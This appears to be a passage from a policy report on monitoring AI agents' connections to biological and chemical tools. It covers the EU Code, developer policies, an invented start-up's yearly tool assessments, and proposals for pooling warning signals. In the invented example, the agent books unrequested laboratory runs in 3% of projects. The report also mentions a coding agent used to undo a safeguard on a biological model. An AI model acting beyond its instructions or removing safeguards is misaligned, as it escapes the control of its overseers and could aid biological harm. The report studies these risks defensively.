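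The deadline for a new assessment depends on who makes the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Adding a tool probably counts as changing the model, because the Code's glossary treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. If a customer adds the tool, the developer only has to update its report within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the grounds for an update.

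The Code also requires evaluators to match the conditions in which people will use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" (scaffolding is the software around the model). These conditions include connections the developer is only considering, so a developer who plans to add a design tool can't rely on a test run without one.

The European Commission considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most model evaluations, so a developer who adds a connector every fortnight would not have time for a full assessment after each change. Instead, the Code lets developers run lighter, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, which can include changes in affordances, and look more closely if the results warrant it. They don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

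Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. This exception avoids most of the repetition that makes fixed dates unpopular. Skipping an update still requires a current register of the model's tools, because the developer must know whether the model has gained any before it can say that nothing has changed.

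The main weakness is the word "materially", which the glossary does not define. A developer could decide that each new connector was immaterial and never assess them together. The Code also covers few companies, and the detergent company would not be one of them. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

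Even those companies can choose another way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to demand information or recall a model was due to begin a year later.

### Developers' policies and US state laws

Anthropic has committed mainly to reporting on a regular schedule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the company's safety policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic added a connector the day after one report, up to six months could pass before the next, unless something else prompted an earlier review.

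Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changes often. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. In April, Anthropic strengthened outside checks by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A customer that relies on the policy should record which version was in force when it made its own assessment.

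OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on events to trigger assessments. The April 2025 version applies to new frontier models, to agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A major new tool could qualify under the last two. A modest database connector probably would not, though OpenAI decides which changes qualify.

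California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves a similar decision to developers. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report whenever they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. In the framework, developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could therefore add the same design tool and reach different conclusions about whether they must publish a report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely, so the same uncertainty is likely to arise there.

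A company subject to several of these rules does not need a separate cycle for each. It could use the strictest trigger from each rule and keep one set of records. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53, and includes a part on updating model reports.

### A year at an invented developer

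Suppose a start-up rents a model from a large developer, adds its own tools, and sells the result to university biology laboratories as a research agent. In January, the agent can only search the web. It solves 36% of 300 harmless tasks. In each task, it is given about a hundred versions of a protein and has to pick one that performs in the top tenth.

The start-up writes its rules before adding anything. It will test every new tool on the same 300 tasks and compare the result with January's 36%. A tool passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain is below 10 percentage points. Only verified users can have a tool that fails. Any tool that can start physical work also needs a test on a dummy service, whatever its score. The start-up's biosecurity adviser chose the 10-point limit by judgement, and another adviser might have chosen 5.

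| Change | Grade | Test ordered | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: read-only sequence database | Low, with bulk downloads switched off | The 300 tasks | Gain of 1 point (−2 to 4) | Release to all users |
| May: protein design tool | High | The 300 tasks, with the database also connected | Gain of 14 points (8 to 20) | Verified users only, with detailed logs |
| September: permission to schedule laboratory runs | High, and higher still in combination with the design tool | The 300 tasks with a dummy laboratory, and 200 routine projects with written limits | Gain of 31 points (24 to 38); 6 projects went outside their limits | The agent prepares each run and a second person approves it |

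The February result is unsurprising because looking up a sequence doesn't tell the agent which version of a protein will work best, and the agent could already find much of the same information through web search. The start-up switches off bulk downloads because the 300 tasks would not detect what a user could do by training another model on the whole database. If a customer later asks for bulk downloads, that request triggers a new assessment.

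The May decision is more contentious. Anyone can still download the design tool, but the test suggests that the agent makes it useful to people who could not run it themselves, and those are the people the start-up's adviser worries about. The restriction will also make some honest customers wait weeks for an identity check.

By September, the agent has been connected to a partner laboratory for three months, but only to read the results of finished runs. The customers now want it to book new runs. In the test, a dummy laboratory returns old measurements for up to five protein versions in each task, and the agent can use them before choosing its final answer. Its success rate rises to 67%. Nobody could have predicted this from the May test, because the design tool got no feedback on which of its suggestions worked.

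The second September test checks whether the agent stays within its instructions. In 6 of 200 projects (3%), it books something nobody asked for, usually extra samples. At that rate, if customers scheduled 400 runs a month, about 12 would go outside the approved project. The start-up therefore requires approval from a second person at the customer's laboratory and asks the partner laboratory to reject any material not on the project's list.

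A dummy laboratory can make an agent look better than it is, so the start-up plans to compare the test results with those from its first three months of real runs.

In December, a scheduled review finds a new function that the triggers missed. The operator of the design tool's server had added it in October, but the script that compares tool lists each night had stopped working after a password change. Verified users had been using the function for two months, and nobody had graded it. The start-up switches it off until the test is done.

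The model's developer also retires the old model in December. The new one solves 49% of the tasks with January's tools and 54% with the design tool added. The tool would pass if compared only with the new model's score without it, because it adds just 5 points, with an interval of 1 to 9. But the new model with the tool scores 18 points higher than January's agent. The tool adds less because the model has become better at the task without it, so relaxing the restriction on that basis would be a mistake. The start-up keeps January's 36% as its baseline and starts to consider whether the model needs restrictions even without the tool.

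### How the cycle fails

A register goes out of date quickly. If each of 40 connections has a 3% chance of changing unnoticed in any month, about 12 entries will be wrong after a year. The triggers compare today's connections with the register, so errors in it also stop them from working. The start-up's script failed silently, and everyone took the lack of messages to mean that nothing had changed. A better script would send a message every night, even when it found no changes, so that somebody would notice if it failed.

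Developers may be tempted to test only at launch because a launch has a budget and a deadline, while a connector added in September may have neither. If the start-up had stopped testing in January, its published score of 36% would still have been accurate for the agent it launched, but customers would have been using an agent that could reach 67%. Publishing the test date and the list of tools with every score would at least let customers notice the difference.

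Some organisations count connections because the number is easy to put on a dashboard. At the start-up, the database and the design tool would each have added one to the count, although the database barely mattered and the design tool led to a restriction. The count would not have changed in September, when the most important change of the year occurred, because the laboratory was already connected and only the permission changed. A short list of high-grade connections, with the permission and last test for each, is much more useful than a total.

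The hardest mistake to avoid is moving a threshold after seeing the result. In May, the start-up's sales manager might point out that the 10-point threshold was somewhat arbitrary and propose passing any tool that gains less than 15. The design tool, which gained 14, would then go to every customer. The manager would be right that the number was arbitrary, which is why the start-up had to set it before anyone knew which products it would affect.

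A developer may have good reason to change a threshold, such as evidence that the tasks are a poor stand-in for dangerous work. The new threshold should apply from the next test, with a written reason. The European Commission's Code similarly requires developers to justify their criteria for acceptable risk in their safety framework and to log how and why they change that framework. The Code also suggests that the executive who supports and monitors risk management should not be responsible for research or product development. A start-up with 15 employees may not have such an executive, but it can at least give the final decision to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on sales.

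Repeating a test until the tool passes has the same effect as raising the threshold. If a tool truly adds 14 points and passes whenever the measured gain is below 10, about one test in ten would pass it by luck, using 300 fresh tasks each time. Over three attempts, the chance of a pass would be roughly 28%. Under the start-up's rule, which requires the whole interval to be below 10, that chance is well under 1%. The stricter rule will sometimes restrict a harmless tool because the test was too small, but the start-up can fix that by writing more tasks.

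## Who can do the monitoring and what they cannot see

The start-up could run its yearly cycle because it had the agent, the list of tools and the logs in one place. These are usually more scattered. A scientist may use one company's model through another company's product, with tools published by a third, and each company has only part of the record.

### What each group can see

The table shows what five groups can learn about capability, connection and use. A deployer is an organisation that sets up an agent for its own staff or customers, as the detergent company did.

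| Group | Capability | Connection | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Tests of their own models, with safeguards on or off | Their built-in tools and connectors, but little about customers' own functions | Sessions on their own services, unless the customer keeps the records |
| Deployers | Tests of their own agents, usually with safeguards on | Every link in their register | Full logs, and who each user is |
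| Tool registries | Nothing about models | Which tools exist and how their publishers describe them | Downloads, or calls if the registry also runs the tool |
| Governments | Tests that developers agree to or the law requires | Developers' reports, surveys of public tools, and their own systems | Reports from companies and suppliers |
| Outside researchers | Tests of any model they can download or get access to | Public tools | Download counts and whatever companies publish |

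Deployers can see the most of what their own agents do, but if the deployer is the person planning harm, the logs are not in honest hands. The Frontier Model Forum believes that developers and deployers can monitor how agents use biological tools, but cannot monitor the wider collection of tools. A registry may list a new tool on the day it comes out, but the people who run it won't know which agents will use the tool.

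Outside researchers can publish findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet, but they depend on companies for access. AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see or stop using them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

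### Four government bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could lead the center to alter or mute its findings, while others hope it will bring more money.

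CAISSI still works on chemistry. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as open to misuse. DualChem begins to fill a gap in chemical testing, but it measures what people can get from a model's answers, so a model connected to chemistry software would need a different test.

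In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. The White House had not published the text by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check whether it also covered biology, chemistry or access to tools.

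The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and published Stein's survey of public tools, so it has looked at both what models can do and what they can connect to. In October, the government announced another £120 million for the institute. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models. The survey did not assess chemical or biological risk, but the institute has the method and now probably the money to do so.

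The EU AI Office may have the most regular account of which data and tools the leading models can reach, because developers send it reports under the European Commission's Code. But the office has to rely on what developers know and choose to report.

The newest of the four is the UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and support. According to Hindustan Times, one of the Lab's two objectives is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's paper, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints, sets a narrower initial task of detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments.

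That initial work does not include monitoring what AI systems can reach. Both companies will give the Lab trusted access to their models, and another firm, Basecamp Research, will provide specialised biological models. This will make the Lab a deployer, so it will need its own register.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is connecting AI agents to scientific data on a much larger scale. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to build a national AI platform for research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) sets out a plan to train scientific models on federal datasets and create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The platform will also power robotic laboratories through "closed-loop" experiments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI system uses the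 results of one experiment to plan the next.

The programme therefore combines databases, models, computing power and laboratory equipment, which most organisations would connect one at a time. The order gave the department 240 days, until July 2026, to review which federal laboratories could run robotic or AI-directed experiments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

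Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). By November 2026, the mission had 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals in fields that include health and biology (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*, 2026). Under two of the October awards, researchers in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a team in Seattle will develop tools for predicting and designing enzymes (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). The enzyme tools would be useful to a detergent company.

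This is ordinary and useful science, and the government is unusually well placed to monitor it because the department operates the platform. The department can require a register entry for every connection and keep the logs itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the platform's security requirements cover classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity standards. Like the duties in September's two biotechnology bills, these requirements mainly keep outsiders away from the data and don't cover what approved researchers' agents do with it.

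In October the Department of Energy released a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). The package covers how to evaluate and monitor agents and how to govern data. Researchers can get a safety review based on Genesis guidance from a coding assistant, but they have to think to ask for it.

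LawAI, a legal research group, sees the order as a timely chance to modernise oversight of research that could be used for good or harm. However, the department would be supervising a programme that it judges by scientific output. An outside reviewer would help, and CAISSI is an obvious candidate. But the October awards alone were worth about 16 times CAISSI's annual budget.

### Where nobody is looking

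When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer can't see which tools that person connects or how they use them. The developer also can't withdraw the model if a later test shows it is dangerous. The Forum worries that people could modify such models or combine them with outside tools in ways that get around safeguards. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users use them through hosting companies, which could keep logs.

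Downloaded tools raise a similar problem, because a publisher can count the downloads of a protein-design program but receives no record of what people design with it. The best time to assess such a tool is before its release. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, GovAI, April 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before the release of open biological models, but that developers carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

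Only the organisations at each end can see private links, such as the one to the detergent company's notebook, and they have good commercial reasons not to disclose them. A government would have to ask about these links or make disclosure a condition of funding, which it could easily do within Genesis.

The monitoring gap most likely to grow involves tools that AI agents write or adapt themselves, which may never appear in any register or survey. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to undo part of a safeguard on an open biological model in a weekend.

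A hosted agent leaves a record of the code it writes, even if the user later runs that code offline, but it is unclear whether anyone checks that record for chemical or biological risk. Righetti and colleagues found that most leading developers test whether their models give out hazardous biological information or help people operate biological tools, but found no sign of systematic tests for modifying or building such tools. Deployers can partly address this for their own agents by logging generated code as they would a tool call and having a specialist grade any program the agent uses repeatedly.

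### Does monitoring mostly observe honest users?

These gaps suggest a serious objection to monitoring. Registers, logs and identity checks all depend on cooperation, and people planning an attack have strong reasons not to cooperate. They can run an open-weight model at home, download some tools and have the agent write the rest. Closer monitoring of hosted services gives them more reason to avoid those services. Honest researchers then face false alarms and lose privacy, while an assessor who sees few alerts may wrongly conclude that few people are planning attacks.

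If most malicious users run everything locally, better filters on a developer's service do little to increase the share it finds. Suppose that 7 in 10 run everything locally and the rest use the developer's service. A developer that identifies 80% of the malicious users on its service finds 24% of all malicious users. Raising its detection rate to 95%, which would be very difficult, increases that share to only 28.5%.

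NIST recommended monitoring to help people assess risk, and data on honest users helps with that because an attacker's agent would run on much the same models and software as a university's. If thousands of students start to finish protein-design projects that used to need a specialist, the tools have become easier for everyone to use. Stein's survey detected the growth of tools that can take actions, even though it had no information about users' intentions. Such trends don't show how many people want to cause harm, so an assessor needs other evidence for that.

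Some people who might be expected to avoid monitored services also use them. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how many attempts the company missed. It is plausible, though, because hosted models are far easier to use than local ones, and the novices who would gain most from an agent are also the least able to set one up themselves. Hosted models will lose some of this advantage as agents get better at installing software for people.

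Someone who hides every digital step still has to obtain materials and equipment. Synthesis screening, for example, works the same way whether the design came from a hosted agent or a laptop. RAND's August 2026 strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that controls on materials or information might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other capable groups might be immune to them. Governments would have to deter those groups by raising the cost of an attack and making it less likely to succeed.

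The objection is therefore strong for skilled, well-funded groups and fairly weak for lone novices. It is also right that an assessor should never treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the risk is low.

### Access, data or materials first

If capable people can avoid monitoring, governments might do better to spend their money on other protections. Righetti and colleagues want policymakers to invest in securing hazardous pathogen data and in physical controls. They expect both to hold up better than refusals and other software safeguards, many of which work only as long as coding is hard.

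Their argument for data controls depends on data being the main constraint on developing dangerous biological tools. If it is, restricting a small amount of data could slow that development considerably. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Producing the protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. A coding agent can reduce the cost of programming, but it can't repeat those experiments.

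Righetti and colleagues acknowledge their uncertainty. Some narrow tasks may need little data, and agents could help gather public data now scattered across many papers. Research funders also continually pay for new data. Righetti and colleagues mention the Genesis programme, which could bring large benefits but might also spread data with hazardous uses.

An agent's skill with software is less useful for getting past physical controls, such as DNA synthesis screening and the oversight of cloud laboratories. However, these controls apply late in the process, and few other safeguards remain if they fail. Suppliers also rarely know whether an agent was involved, so these controls provide very little information about how AI is changing the risk.

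Other researchers propose a wider range of measures. The priorities in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) include filters for biological design tools, rewards for people who report safety flaws, better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment, and checks on audit logs before DNA synthesis. The Forum also wants safeguards across models, tools and infrastructure. Its members run the main hosted services, so its advice naturally puts heavy emphasis on monitoring their own agents.

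The case for physical controls is strongest when the goal is to prevent an attack, because they apply even to people who avoid every monitored service. Access monitoring is a weak barrier, but it costs relatively little and can warn the people who run the other controls. A DNA supplier, for example, can't update its screening for a new class of design tool until it knows that agents are using it. Different organizations can also pay for each control: developers and deployers for logs, suppliers for screening, and research funders for secure data. Righetti and colleagues prefer some of these layers to others but recommend using them all together.

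### Pooling weak signals

RAND's strategy has nine mitigations that reinforce one another. Steph Guerra, its lead author, previously built up the US government's capacity at NIST to test AI models for national security risks. In an October podcast from RAND (2026), she said that someone could get around any one of the measures if it were used alone. The report focuses on extreme events, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

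The strategy combines access controls with detection. Someone preparing an attack might try several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different vendors. Each company would see something slightly odd that probably has an innocent explanation. RAND argues that the pattern becomes recognisable when somebody analyses these signals together, and that this requires a central information-sharing system, which no organisation can provide alone.

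To illustrate the possible gain, suppose the same million people use an AI service, a DNA supplier and a chemical supplier, and 10 of them are malicious. Each company flags half of the malicious customers and 1% of the honest ones, and its flags are independent of the others'.

| Who goes on the list for review | Malicious customers on the list | Honest customers on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged by one particular company | 5 | About 10,000 |
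| Anyone flagged by at least two companies | 5 | About 300 |
| Anyone flagged by all three | About 1 | About 1 |

Requiring two flags finds as many malicious customers as one company would find alone, with about 3% of the review work. Requiring all three flags produces a very short list but misses most malicious customers.

The assumption that flags are independent favours pooling. A virologist's questions, DNA orders and chemical purchases may all look unusual for the same legitimate reason. If every company flags the same 5,000 honest researchers, all of them go on the two-flag list, and pooling is then only about twice as efficient as relying on one company. A shared system would need to record when somebody has already checked a researcher's work. It would also need to link three accounts belonging to the same person, which is difficult when a malicious customer uses different names.

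RAND includes legal clarification among the investments its strategy needs. A DNA supplier may not know whether privacy law allows it to tell an AI company that it has refused a customer. Competitors that share customer information may worry about competition law, and a company may worry about being sued if it reports someone wrongly. The rules will differ between countries, but an attacker can easily buy from several.

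Companies also have commercial reasons not to share warning signs. An order can reveal an unreleased product, as the egg-stain project showed, and customers may prefer a supplier that doesn't discuss their orders with others. In response to customers' objections, Anthropic plans to let them store their own records. This protects trade secrets, but anyone trying to pool warnings would then have to persuade each customer to share, when persuading Anthropic might have been enough before.

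Intelligence agencies may know which signals matter most but be unable to tell a company because the information is secret. The company then sends in warnings without learning whether they were right, so it has no way to improve its filters. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing the full list of warning signs would help malicious people avoid them. But outsiders also need to know how often the system wrongly accuses scientists. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the Trump administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and argued that officials should explain such decisions in public.

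A pilot could avoid some of these problems by sharing very little. Each company could report only its closed accounts and refused orders to a body that none of them controls, giving a coded customer identity, a date and a broad reason for each. That body could publish its error rates every year without revealing its warning signs.

Checking audit logs before DNA synthesis, one of the priorities in the 2026 paper, would not require a central body. The detergent company would send its supplier the agent's log with the order, and the supplier could see how the agent arrived at the 20 enzymes. The company would have to trust the supplier with its product plans, and the supplier would need some assurance that the log was genuine, such as a signature from the service that ran the agent. A customer with a home-made agent could not provide that signature, so the supplier would have reason to ask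 more questions.
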